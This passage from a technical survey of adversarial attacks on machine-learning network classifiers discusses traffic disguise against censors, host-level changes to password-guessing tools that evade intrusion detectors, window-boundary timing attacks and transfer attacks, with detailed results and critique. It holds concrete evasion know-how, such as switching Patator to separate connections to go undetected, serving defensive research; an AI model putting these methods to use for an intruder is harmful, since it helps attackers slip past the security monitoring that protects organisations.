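But 82.0% is only a lower bound on $V_{\text{all}}$, like the result of any heuristic search, because it is the rate that one trained generator achieved. The experiment doesn't rule out a better packet-by-packet method that exceeds 82.0%, although that may seem unlikely after a result of 33.2%.

The paper itself contains higher full-window rates. NetGuise normally allocates its padding and delay in packet order, which can leave too little for later packets. Distributing the same totals across the whole window raised targeted evasion from 82.4% to 83.6% in a test on VANT. When Wu and colleagues attacked the exact classifier they had used for training, the rate on VANT reached 93.9%, compared with 79.5% against a separately trained classifier of the same design. The attacker with the higher rate knows more about the classifier, but the packets and permitted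 changes are the same.

An older comparison shows that knowing the whole connection doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Mockingbird, another defence against website identification, needs the whole connection in advance. According to Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, it reduced Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy to 35.2% with about 56% extra traffic. Nasr and colleagues' blind insertions reduced accuracy to 8% with 11% extra traffic. The two methods change traffic differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the connection in advance.

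The packet-by-packet rate isn't an upper limit either. On VANT, that version added only 3.02% padding, although the rules allowed 30%. Saving padding may have been the right choice, or the version may have learned to use it badly. The fall of 48.8 percentage points therefore measures how much NetGuise lost by working in time order, and a method designed for live use from the start might lose less.

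Liu, Diallo and Patras (2023) designed such a method, Amoeba, which chooses each packet's size and delay from the packets so far. It first learns by trial and error from a classifier's decisions to allow or block traffic. It evaded six classifiers about 94% of the time on average, using traffic from Tor and from V2Ray, a tool that hides traffic inside encrypted connections. That rate isn't comparable with NetGuise's, because the classifiers had only two labels and Amoeba could alter traffic far more freely. It could split packets, and it had no fixed limit on padding, which made up 39% to 65% of the data sent in all but one test. NetGuise could add at most 30% extra bytes, or about 23% of the data sent.

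In Wu and colleagues' packet-by-packet test, Amoeba averaged only 13.89% on VANT, but they forbade splitting and imposed their own limits. Their version also queried the classifier at every packet, whereas the original uses the classifier's output only during training. Its results were erratic, at 40.00% after five packets and 2.86% after ten. The five-packet result was higher than any packet-by-packet result for NetGuise.

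Amoeba also describes a way for the user to avoid predicting later packets. Choosing an action took 0.37 milliseconds, longer than 67.5% of the gaps between packets in the same direction, so the paper suggests preparing complete sequences of packet sizes and delays in advance. The user's proxy and the relay would both store sequences that had already evaded the classifier, fit the real data into them, and send dummy packets when there was no real data to send. In a test on Tor traffic, dummy data made up 61–76% of everything sent, and added delay made up 38–63% of the total time.

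That adds a lot of overhead, but the disguise no longer depends on what the user's application does next. NetGuise's rules exclude it because they forbid splitting packets or adding new ones. How much a live attacker is hindered by not knowing later packets therefore depends on which changes to the traffic are allowed, and an evaluator who allows only a few kinds may overestimate the disadvantage.

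### Retraining by both sides

A censor that collects disguised traffic can train its classifier to recognise it, and the user can then train a new disguise. Liu and colleagues left open whether this contest would stabilise for Amoeba. Wu and colleagues ran four rounds of it on VANT, using the full-window version of NetGuise.

In each round, they trained a new generator and used it to disguise the test connections. They gave the disguised connections their true labels, mixed them in equal numbers with the original training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch. The next generator then faced that classifier. Targeted evasion fell as follows:

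| Rounds of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise, full window | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| BAP, same test | 18.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The starting rate differs slightly from 82.0% because this test used four particular pairs of blocked and allowed applications. The next best method, a version of PANTS that attacks a substitute classifier, ended at 17.8%.

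NetGuise lost 19.6 percentage points in the first round, then 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3 in the next three. If each further loss were between half and three fifths of the previous one, the rate would level off at about 39% or 40%. Four rounds are too few to make that projection reliable, but nothing in them suggests that the censor would soon defeat NetGuise completely.

The classifier trained on earlier disguises of the same connections it was later tested on, which may have made it look better than it would on new ones. But each new classifier received only the latest disguises and may have forgotten older ones, so a censor that kept every disguise might have done better. The results leave out how often the retrained classifiers mislabelled allowed traffic, although Wu and colleagues warn that this could become a problem.

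The 43.5% is higher than the 33.2% that the packet-by-packet version reached on VANT before any retraining, so it can't be read as a live user's chance of success after four rounds.

### Longer observation and fewer features

Wu and colleagues also changed the classifier's input, again using VANT and the full-window version, which altered only the first 30 packets. The F1 score, measured here on unaltered traffic, combines missed and mistaken identifications, and 100% is perfect.

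| Classifier's input | F1 on unaltered traffic | Targeted evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| 30 packets, without sizes | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| 30 packets, directions only | 41.5% | 2.74% |

Waiting for more packets cut evasion without hurting accuracy, though it also means the censor lets more of each blocked connection through and stores more about every connection. But NetGuise stopped disguising connections at packet 30 even when the classifier used 100, so the test measures how well the longer window works against a user who hasn't noticed it. A user who knew about it could keep padding and delaying, because the proxy and the relay handle the later packets too.

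A censor could also use information other than these features. NetGuise leaves the opening messages of an encrypted connection unchanged, and these can identify the program that sent them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a censor could become suspicious if a connection has the packet sizes of one application and the opening messages of another, but they did not test a classifier that compares the two.

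Removing packet sizes takes away one of the user's two tools, but it also makes the classifier much worse at ordinary classification. The direction-only classifier receives the same input before and after the disguise, because under NetGuise's rules the user cannot change the sequence of packet directions. The 2.74% is the share of these connections that it would have given the target label anyway.

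That protection is complete against an attacker who can only pad and delay packets, but it disappears once the attacker can insert them. Deep Fingerprinting also relied only on packet directions, and Nasr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 8% by inserting dummy packets at positions chosen before the connection began.

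## Changing the attacker's action instead of the recorded traffic

Padding or delaying individual packets takes special software, and often a cooperating relay. An intruder who has just taken over an office laptop may have neither, but can still change the settings of an ordinary attack tool or switch to another tool. Verkerken and colleagues tested how such changes affect detection. In their main experiment, changing one character in the command that starts a password-guessing tool caused several detectors to go from catching nearly every attack flow to catching none.

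### Same goal and machines, different operations

In a host-level change, the attacker pursues the same goal from the same machines but with different operations. Verkerken and colleagues also require that the attacker gains no extra machines or privileges and expects the detector to catch the original operations, since otherwise the attacker would have no reason to change them. For example, an attacker scanning for open ports may probe each port by hand with a different program, provided that program is on the machine.

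Apruzzese and colleagues described this idea in 2021, before it had a name. They pointed out that an attacker who wants a longer flow has to modify the malware's logic so that it sends different packets, for example with delays between them. With a host-level change like this, the attacker produces new traffic, whereas the transformations of Pierazzi and colleagues alter an existing malicious sample.

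Attackers can also edit recorded traffic and replay it from their own machine. Verkerken and colleagues accept this as a host-level change if the attacker has the necessary rights, and a common replay tool requires administrator rights. The evaluator must then test the detector on traffic captured from the network during the replay, not on the edited file. Packet edits like those of Han and colleagues would have to meet both conditions.

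### The search for earlier tests

Verkerken and colleagues looked for earlier papers that tried to evade a detector by running different commands on the attacker's machine, and found none. Nearly all the papers they reviewed edited recorded packets or features. They had collected 316 papers from three earlier reviews and from the works citing three well-known studies of realistic attacks. A keyword search reduced these to 201, which two researchers examined by hand.

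The probable reason is that researchers who rely on a public dataset can't return to its machines to run another command, and only 12 of the 201 papers collected new traffic from a real network. The group acknowledges that its selection may have missed relevant work, so the result is strong evidence that the approach was neglected but doesn't prove that nobody had tried it.

Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards realistic problem-space adversarial attacks against machine learning in network intrusion detection*, came close to changing the attacker's action. They delayed traffic by changing the network settings of the attacking machine. Verkerken and colleagues note that this requires administrator rights and slows everything the machine sends to the target, including harmless traffic. They would accept the method for an attacker with those rights, but found no threat model in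 the paper that includes this access.

### One option in a password-guessing tool

The main experiment uses Patator, a tool that tries one password after another on a server running SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. One option sets whether Patator keeps guessing over the same connection until the server closes it or opens a new connection for every guess. Common server software closes a connection after six failed guesses. The attacker has the same goal and needs the same rights with either setting.

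All the Patator traffic in CICIDS17 and CICIDS18, two widely used public datasets, uses shared connections. Verkerken and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 80% of the records in corrected versions of these datasets and tested them on the rest. The models caught at least 99.3% of the held-out Patator records and raised false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones.

The group then needed Patator traffic with separate connections, which neither dataset contains. They produced it with ConCap, a traffic generator that Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) had built for such tests. ConCap runs an attacking and a target machine in isolated containers, captures the packets between them and labels the resulting flow records. The group configured both machines to match those in the datasets' documentation.

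They also ran the attack on a real home network with more than 35 active devices, where one laptop guessed passwords on another. Here they could record both settings, so they trained models on each and tested them on the other. The table gives the detection rates after the change:

| Model | CICIDS17, trained on Patator only | CICIDS17, trained on all attacks | CICIDS18, trained on Patator only | Home, shared to separate | Home, separate to shared |
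|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The gradient-boosted trees seemed to withstand the change on CICIDS17, with a detection rate of 98.6%. When the training data also included the dataset's other attacks, the rate fell below 0.1%. The additional attacks moved the decision boundary, but neither training set included password guessing over separate connections, so the original 98.6% may have been luck.

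The support vector machine and the neural network are exceptions in the last column. When trained on separate connections, both caught every record of shared ones. When trained on shared connections and tested on separate ones, the neural network caught none. The distance between the two kinds of traffic is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference, which depends on where training happened to place the boundary.

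More elaborate detectors did no better on CICIDS17. An autoencoder, a recurrent neural network and ChatGPT 5.4, which received labelled examples in its prompt, each caught about 99% or more of the original traffic but missed every record when the attacker used separate connections.

The home network gives the clearest evidence because the same laptops produced both kinds of traffic and only the option differed. But it included only one pair of machines, and each home model was trained on only one setting of one tool.

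### Other tools, networks and operating systems

Verkerken and colleagues next tried two other password-guessing tools, Hydra and Medusa, against the models trained on Patator with shared connections. Neither tool needs extra rights. They also kept Patator and its original setting but changed the conditions around it. In one test they generated traffic under 24 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication, and in another they replaced the attacking machine's operating system with a newer version. Each cell gives the detection rate of the CICIDS17 model, then that of the CICIDS18 model:

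| Model | Hydra | Medusa | Altered network | Newer operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.9% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 74.3% / 72.9% | 75.0% / 75.0% |
| Random forest | 1.8% / 0% | 65.8% / 0% | 99.3% / 0% | 84.9% / 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 2.1% / 0% | 0.5% / 0% | 88.3% / 72.9% | 95.6% / 75.0% |
| Support vector machine | 89.0% / 89.5% | 21.4% / 33.4% | 74.9% / 73.3% | 75.0% / 75.0% |
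| Neural network | 94.1% / 90.2% | 22.1% / 87.9% | 82.2% / 74.9% | 76.8% / 75.0% |

Changing the network conditions requires administrator rights, and the group calls the new operating system "almost-invalid" because an attacker would need physical access to install it. Yet these two changes usually evaded detection less often than switching to a different tool did. An evaluator who assumes that attackers with more privileges are harder to detect could therefore test the wrong changes first.

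An attacker with ordinary rights has three alternatives here: separate connections, Hydra and Medusa. If the attacker picks whichever one a given model handles worst, no CICIDS17 model catches more than 1.8% of the flows, and no CICIDS18 model catches any. These figures are exact worst cases for the three alternatives, because the evaluator can try them all, but they do not cover other tools. They also depend on the attacker knowing which alternative to pick. An attacker who guessed wrongly and chose Hydra against the CICIDS17 neural network would trigger an alert on 94.1% of the flows.

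The random forest trained on CICIDS18 caught no generated traffic, even when Patator used shared connections, as in the attack the model had learned. The model may have failed to recognise anything that ConCap produced. If so, its failure to detect separate connections is little evidence of that option's effect. Generating the original attack under the original conditions would settle this, but the group reports no detection rate for such a run. The generator is less likely to explain the other models' results, since they still caught at least 73% of its shared-connection traffic under altered conditions.

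The evidence for ConCap's realism comes from its own developers. They compared its traffic with real network traffic for ten activities and found negligible differences. They also report that its flow records work like those from benchmark datasets and a real home network when used with trained models. Models' dependence on the network that supplied their training traffic is still a known concern. *USB-IDS-TC*, by Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, presents a dataset of denial-of-service attacks under different network conditions, created to study this dependence.

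In further tests on CICIDS17 with other attacks, the five models still caught 57% to 71% of the records from an altered port scan, partly because some of the new scans resembled those in the training data. They caught at most 20% of an altered web attack that sends many guessed requests, and none of a slow denial-of-service attack that ties up a server's connections.

These results are less reliable than the password-guessing ones. The port-scan rates are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test used very few records. The models also missed the denial-of-service variants that used the tool's default settings, so at least part of that failure wasn't caused by evasion. On another dataset, of connected household devices, the group couldn't identify the commands behind the original attacks, so it couldn't say exactly what it had changed.

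### Why the features moved so far

One connection that carries six guesses produces a very different flow record from a connection that carries one. In the home network, Verkerken and colleagues compared the average values of many features. Moving from separate to shared connections had these effects:

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Flow duration | +416% |
| Packets received from the server | +155% |
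| Packets carrying an acknowledgement flag | +111% |
| Packets sent | +60% |
| Bytes per second | −72% |

A norm budget of 10% per feature allows much smaller changes than this. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* used a larger budget, also on a corrected version of CICIDS17. Its largest realistic setting let a typical feature change by a factor of about 1.9, still well below the factor of about five for flow duration in the home network. Under these smaller edits, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees trained on six families of attack still detected 99.7% of the malicious flows. When passwords were guessed over separate connections, Verkerken and colleagues' random forest caught 7.3% of the guessing and their gradient-boosted trees caught under 0.1%, although both were trained on all the attacks in the dataset.

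The two experiments used different alert thresholds and processed the data differently, so the size of that gap is imprecise. Still, the results show how a real detector, like detector B in the earlier example, could score well in a norm-limited test but miss an attack after the attacker changes a setting.

The change is a small burden for the attacker in this case. If each shared connection carried six guesses, six separate connections would together take about 16% longer, judging by the durations. They would also send nearly four times as many packets and create six times as many flow records. A detector that counts connections per machine might detect the increase even if no single record looked unusual. Verkerken and colleagues expect that a detector based on which machines communicate would be unaffected, because the same two machines would still be communicating.

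### The failed imitation

Instead of running the attack, an evaluator might try editing existing records to match the traffic it would produce. Verkerken and colleagues tried this with the home-network data. A shared connection carries up to six guesses, so they multiplied the packet and byte counts of the separate-connection records by six and recalculated the features that depend on them. For the opposite change, they divided by six. The edited records satisfied the arithmetic rules that earlier feature-space attacks often broke.

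They tested each edited record on models trained on the real traffic it was supposed to imitate. All five models detected the real traffic nearly perfectly, so they should have detected a good imitation almost as well. The support vector machine and the neural network detected the edited records, but the decision tree, random forest and gradient-boosted trees missed every one.

The edit probably went wrong by scaling all the packets with the number of guesses, including those for the handshake and key exchange at the start of each SSH connection, which don't increase with more guesses. If opening and closing a connection takes 14 packets and each guess takes four, one guess needs 18 packets and six guesses over the same connection need 38, about twice as many. Multiplying 18 by six gives 108 packets, while dividing 38 by six gives about six, too few even to open the connection. In the real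 traffic, sent packets rose by 60% and received packets by 155%, far below the 500% that the edit assumed.

This error is in the opposite direction from the norm-budget error. Someone who trusted the edited records would report that three detectors miss traffic that they actually catch. A consistency check would not have exposed the mistake, because the numbers agreed with each other, even though they described traffic that Patator doesn't produce.

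The group could have used the measured differences to improve the imitation. They decided against it because measuring them requires running the attack, after which nobody needs an imitation. That reasoning is right for a test on the same network. Measurements from one network might still help predict the effect on another where the evaluator can't run attacks, but the group did not test this.

Editing the recorded packets would be even harder. The researcher would have to delete the shared connections and invent separate ones, including their handshakes, key exchanges, acknowledgements and any retransmissions the network might have caused. Verkerken and colleagues see no humanly feasible way to do this accurately.

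### Adversarial change or distribution shift

A sceptic could describe all these results as an ordinary failure to generalise. The models were trained on one way of guessing passwords and tested on another. Traffic in use often differs from traffic in training, a difference researchers call distribution shift, and detectors can fail on it even when no attacker is looking for a weakness. Verkerken and colleagues picked a plausible alternative and measured the result, without searching for a weakness.

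They answer that whether a host-level change counts as an "adversarial perturbation" is a matter of opinion. The term traditionally means a minimal change to the model's input, but in security it has come to include changes that are small for the attacker but large for the model, such as edits to malware's source code. The attacker alters the command because they expect a detector to be monitoring the traffic, and they don't care whether the new traffic lies far from the training data as long as it evades detection.

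The reply settles what an evaluator should test, because the missed attack does the same damage under either name. It leaves open how far the results apply to detectors in general. Even the models trained on all the attacks in CICIDS17 had examples of only one way of guessing SSH passwords. A company that trained its detector on several tools and settings might see much smaller losses, but the experiments don't measure how much smaller.

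When new variants turn up by chance, the average detection rate over the likely ones is a sensible forecast, but the lowest rate matters more when attackers choose variants to avoid detection. The CICIDS17 neural network caught 0%, 22.1% and 94.1% of the traffic from the three unprivileged alternatives. The average is 38.7%, but the network would catch none of the traffic from an attacker who found the first alternative.

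*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* measured distribution shift more directly. For each of six attack families, it reports the detection rate of models trained on the other five, at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. The comparison with small edits to familiar attacks, on CICIDS17, is stark:

| Model | Familiar attacks, worst small edits | Unseen families, average | Unseen password guessing |
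|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 57.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 99.7% | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 2.3% |

Robustness to small edits of known attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model will recognise new ones. The two tree models are equally robust to such edits, but one detects nearly twice as many unseen attacks as the other. Models don't always miss unseen attacks, though. In the same experiment on CICIDS18, both tree models caught all the password guessing without having seen any in training, while the convolutional network caught 7.3%.

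On CICIDS17, the gradient-boosted trees ranked unseen port scans above most benign traffic, with a ROC AUC of 0.949, but detected only about 10% of them at the 1% false-alarm threshold. Verkerken and colleagues' models raised even fewer false alarms. Some of the password-guessing records they missed may have scored just below the alert threshold, so a company willing to handle more false alarms might catch them. Publishing detection rates at several false-alarm rates would show whether this is so.

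Results can also differ between training runs. The random forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three, although only the random sampling and initialisation had changed. Verkerken and colleagues also averaged over five runs, so a mean such as 49.0% could describe a model that detects about half of the attack traffic in every run or one that detects most of it in some runs and little in others.

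Deliberate changes and ordinary drift can occur together. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, edited malicious packets recorded in an organisation with more than 300 machines and tested 48 detectors over periods of eight days and four years. The simulated attacker did not know that the detectors were already outdated. The edits lowered detection overall, but in some cases they backfired. An outdated detector may miss the original attack and catch the altered one, so an evaluator needs to test both.

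The host-level study, which Apruzzese also worked on, classes adding these junk bytes to packets as a change to recorded data. Drift combined with host-level changes therefore remains untested.

### Retraining on the variants

Verkerken and colleagues countered each change individually by adding 80% of the new variant's malicious records to the training data. Every model then detected more than 99.9% of the remaining 20%, and the group saw no drop in performance on the original traffic.

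The test was easy because records from the same generated attack appeared in both training and testing. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports that the convolutional network's detection of familiar attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2% under a harder split, in which the test records came from later in each recording. Verkerken and colleagues considered a split by time unnecessary because they had collected their data over a short period. A second recording on another day, or from another machine, would give a better idea of how well the repair lasts.

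Even a lasting repair covers only the variant in the training data. The group says that one round of adversarial training can't protect against every possible host-level change. Training on edited features is unlikely to cover the remaining changes. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) applied a feature-space attack and an attack on the traffic itself to denial-of-service data, and they question whether training on the feature-space attack protects against the traffic attack. The botnet detectors that resisted realistic attacks after such training had been tested only against attacks that added to existing traffic, within the same distance budget.

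Not every command option needs its own training data. In attacks on a single target, changing the number of parallel threads in Patator affected neither the flow records nor detection. Verkerken and colleagues recommend finding out which options affect which features before running a large set of tests. One recording may then be enough for several commands.

They also warn that training on too many variants of one attack could make a detector worse at recognising others. Adding training data can have such side effects, as when the gradient-boosted trees fell from 98.6% to under 0.1%. A useful next experiment would be to train a detector on all but one of the password-guessing tools and settings, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each. That would show whether the detector learns something common to password guessing or only memorises the variants it has seen.

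## Attackers who cannot see the detector's answers

An attacker who guesses passwords over separate connections can evade some detectors without knowing anything about them. Switching to Hydra, a password-guessing tool, might trigger an alert, but the attacker can't tell which choice is better without seeing the detector's answers. Many intrusion detectors send alerts to an analyst and return nothing to the sender. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives.

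### Doubtful and possible routes in an attack tree

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) uses an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the conditions for reaching it. The tree has one branch for attackers who edit the feature vector and another for those who edit packets. An attacker who edits packets must keep the traffic valid, keep the attack working, handle side effects and work out which packet changes produce the desired features. The last step requires some knowledge of the detector, so this attacker also faces most of the difficulties of editing the feature vector.

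| Condition | Type | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the feature vector | Ability | Doubtful | It exists only inside the detector |
| Keep the attack working after editing packets | Ability | Uncertain | Studies seldom check |
| Get inside information about the model or its features | Knowledge | Doubtful | Organisations keep their configurations private |
| Query the detector | Access | Doubtful | Only the defenders see its output |
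| Guess which features it uses | Knowledge | Uncertain | Public datasets offer hints but no guarantee |
| Infer its behaviour from side channels, such as response times | Access | Possible | It needs no direct answers |
| Learn about its training data and build a substitute | Knowledge | Possible | It needs no queries |
| Change packets blindly | Ability | Possible | It needs neither knowledge nor answers |

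The "type" column is not in the tree. It matters because a test can assume knowledge that an attacker might lack, but should not do the same for abilities.

elShehaby and Matrawy found a published example of each possible route, and a catch in each. The junk bytes that Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi added to packets required no knowledge, but sometimes made the traffic easier to detect. A side-channel attack by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini observes response times, processor use and dropped packets. These also vary with network load and hardware, and the long observation period gives defenders time to notice the intruder. Debicha and colleagues' Adv-Bot trains a substitute model on traffic captured by infected machines, but assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

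Some threat models give the attacker enough control of the detector to see its output, but elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such an attacker could find an evasion by trial and error and would not need gradients. This is a good objection to letting the attacker query a detector that only alerts an analyst. If the detector blocks traffic, though, the attacker can see its answers, and NetMasquerade learned from them. The tree also has no branch for host-level changes. The password guesser neither edits packets nor works backwards from features, so doubts about those steps don't apply to it.

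### Retraining against old gradients

Even an attacker who learns the model's parameters may find them out of date by the time the attack is ready. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (CICIDS18 above), which is divided by day. They removed outliers, balanced the training classes, selected 50 features, and used an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine as detectors. Each day they merged the new data with all previous days' data, drew a random sample and retrained the models without adding adversarial examples.

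The simulated attacker knew the model completely on day *n* and could edit its features. It used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method (BIM), which also takes repeated gradient steps. The attacks on the next two days still used the gradients from day *n*. Each cell gives accuracy, then detection rate, in per cent:

| Model | Attack | Before attack | Day *n* | Day *n*+1 | Day *n*+2 |
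|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | FGSM | 99.7 / 100 | 75.6 / 51.3 | 93.8 / 88.0 | 96.6 / 89.6 |
| Neural network | PGD | 99.7 / 100 | 75.0 / 50.1 | 94.6 / 89.6 | 92.9 / 86.1 |
| Neural network | BIM | 99.7 / 100 | 75.0 / 50.1 | 94.6 / 89.5 | 93.0 / 86.3 |
| Convolutional network | FGSM | 99.7 / 100 | 84.2 / 99.5 | 95.7 / 99.9 | 98.9 / 99.7 |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 99.7 / 100 | 58.4 / 92.0 | 93.0 / 96.9 | 97.1 / 98.2 |
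| Convolutional network | BIM | 99.7 / 100 | 68.8 / 93.9 | 93.2 / 96.9 | 97.9 / 98.7 |
| Support vector machine | Each of the three | 99.8 / 100 | 15.0 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 |

(The 89.6 in the top row is probably a misprint, because the accuracy and F1 score published with it imply about 93.6.)

The accuracy figures exaggerate the evasion, because the attacks altered harmless records as well as malicious ones. Under PGD, the convolutional network still caught 92.0% of malicious records on day *n*. Its accuracy fell to 58.4% because it flagged about three quarters of the harmless records, assuming equal class sizes in the test set, which seems likely from the figures. A real evader has no control over other people's harmless traffic and nothing to gain from making it look malicious. The convolutional network therefore suffered little evasion that retraining could reduce.

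The ordinary neural network is a better test. On day *n*, PGD got half of the malicious records past it. Retraining reduced this to 10.4% a day later and 13.9% the day after that, with the attack still using gradients from day *n*.

The support vector machine's complete recovery is puzzling. A linear model adds up its features with weights $w_i$ and flags a record if the total is high enough. FGSM with step $\varepsilon$ lowers that total by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If retraining changes the weights to $v_i$, the old attack lowers the total by

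$$\varepsilon \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i).$$

This stays large as long as most of the weight keeps its sign. Since each day's training sample also drew on earlier days, many signs should have stayed the same. Either few did, or the remaining drop was too small to move any malicious record across the boundary. Publishing the two sets of weights would show which explanation is right.

The attacker never adapted to the retrained models. elShehaby and Matrawy describe the design as a test of the strongest attacker against the simplest kind of retraining, but the strongest attacker would have had the retrained models' gradients. The day *n*+1 model also came from ordinary training, so nothing in the experiment suggests that a new attack on it would have failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, adapted attacks circumvented seven of nine image defences that one conference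 had accepted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls tests against attackers who don't adapt "of very limited utility".

The experiment does address the narrower question of how quickly one stolen copy of a model loses its usefulness. But the study doesn't state how much the attacks could change a record or compare those changes with random ones of the same size. Such a comparison would test the suggestion that frequent retraining makes crafted changes comparable to noise.

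*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) has a better design for this purpose, although the roles are reversed, with the defender disguising traffic and the attacker running the classifier. It tests one attacker trained only on undisguised traffic and another trained from scratch on traffic with the disguise it will face. A retraining study could likewise report results for both gradients computed before retraining and gradients computed after it.

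### Shifting packets across a window boundary

Retraining the detector should have less effect on an attack that never used the model's parameters. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes such an attack, the Phantom State Attack, on detectors for industrial devices. It changes only the timing of the attacker's own packets and makes no queries to the detector.

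The target detector divides time into two-second windows. For each flow in each window, it computes the packet count, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. The attack moves packets into a neighbouring window. For a packet at time $t$ and windows of length $T$, the distance to the nearest boundary is

$$d = \min(t \bmod T,\; T - t \bmod T).$$

The attack moves the packet if $d$ is smaller than a budget $\beta = \min(\sigma, \Delta_{\max})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the flow's own gaps and $\Delta_{\max}$ is a cap between 0.1 and 1 second. It then adds a random extra shift, keeping the total shift within the budget. With a budget of 0.25 seconds, a packet at 3.9 seconds lands between 4.0 and 4.15, in the next window. A packet at 3.0 seconds is too far from a boundary, so the attack does not move it.

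An attacker who knows nothing about the model still has to guess where the windows begin and end. Common tools use only a few window lengths, so the length can be guessed. The starting point is harder to guess because it depends on when the detector began its capture. Ennaji and colleagues announce three tests, one with wrongly guessed windows, one in which packets can only be delayed, and one with random timing changes, but they give no results.

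They tested three models on two datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense. Success means that a window the detector used to flag no longer triggers an alert. The table shows success rates at the one-second cap, along with the number of queries that a query-based attack made against the random forest:

| Traffic | Random forest | Neural network | Gradient-boosted trees | Queries by the other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
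| **ToN-IoT** | | | | |
| Backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% | 29,120 |
| Denial of service | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 21,930 |
| Distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 328,870 |
| Scanning | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 2,030 |
| Interception | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10 |
| Ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% | 15,360 |
| Password attacks | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 242,070 |
| **DataSense** | | | | |
| Denial of service | 79.4% | 91.4% | 81.1% | – |
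| Distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% | – |
| Malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% | – |
| Interception | 24.8% | 53.4% | 26.5% | – |
| Web attacks | 7.9% | 13.4% | 6.4% | – |
| Password guessing | 28.8% | 65.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% | – |

The same kind of attack can give opposite results on different datasets. In DataSense, the denial-of-service traffic is slow and ties up connections with few packets, so moving one or two can change a window substantially. In ToN-IoT, the attack also moved packets in the denial-of-service, scanning and password traffic, but this hardly ever changed the detector's answer. Two other ToN-IoT categories had too few flows with enough packets to test. Some of the larger numbers are also unstable, since the interception results rest on about 16 flows and the ransomware rate for the neural network had a standard deviation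 of 19 percentage points across five runs.

Moving every packet out of a window leaves no record to flag, and the success rate counts this as an evasion. Ennaji and colleagues promise a separate rate for windows that still contain packets, but their results table has only one rate per model. The difference matters because the packets have only gone next door, where they may still trigger an alert. An intruder usually has to get through every window. If a flow spans ten windows and each evades independently with a probability of 86.7%, the whole flow escapes only 24% of the time. (Windows from one flow are unlikely to be independent, so a real test should count flows.)

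The query-based attack had a higher success rate on backdoor traffic, but the study doesn't report the rate, so the number of queries per successful evasion can't be calculated. The attack also edited features directly, unlike the Phantom State Attack, and it can't run if the detector returns no answers.

Ennaji and colleagues shifted timestamps in recorded traffic and sent no packets. Their procedure can swap two packets by moving one from 3.9 to 4.1 seconds and the other from 4.1 to 3.9, although the researchers say it preserves packet order. A sender also can't send a reply before receiving the message it answers.

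Their check for arithmetic consistency rejected between 2.6% and 15.1% of the altered backdoor windows, depending on the cap. Features computed from actual timestamps should never contradict one another, so the check probably rejects some unusual but possible traffic.

The attack's changes to the traffic can also be detected. On backdoor traffic, a monitor that compares expected and observed packet times missed 92.2% of the altered traffic at the smallest cap but only 34.3% at the largest, where the attack moves the most packets.

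### Practising on a substitute model

An attacker who wants more guidance than blind changes offer can train a substitute detector, find inputs that evade it, and hope they also evade the real one. These transfer attacks often fail when the two detectors are different kinds of model. For example, a neural network and a set of decision trees divide the same data differently. In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) address this with ETA, an attack that combines several kinds of model in one substitute and gives more weight to those that are harder to fool.

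Because the substitute includes decision trees, ETA estimates which direction to move the features by making small random changes and comparing the substitute's scores. It concentrates on features that are both important to the model and sensitive to change. After each step, it applies the constraints by holding some features fixed, keeping others within the range seen for that type of attack, and recalculating dependent features.

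On traffic from the Mirai botnet, the mixed substitute gave up some success against a neural network and gained a great deal against other models:

| Target | Attack from a neural-network substitute | ETA |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 98.7% | 84.6% |
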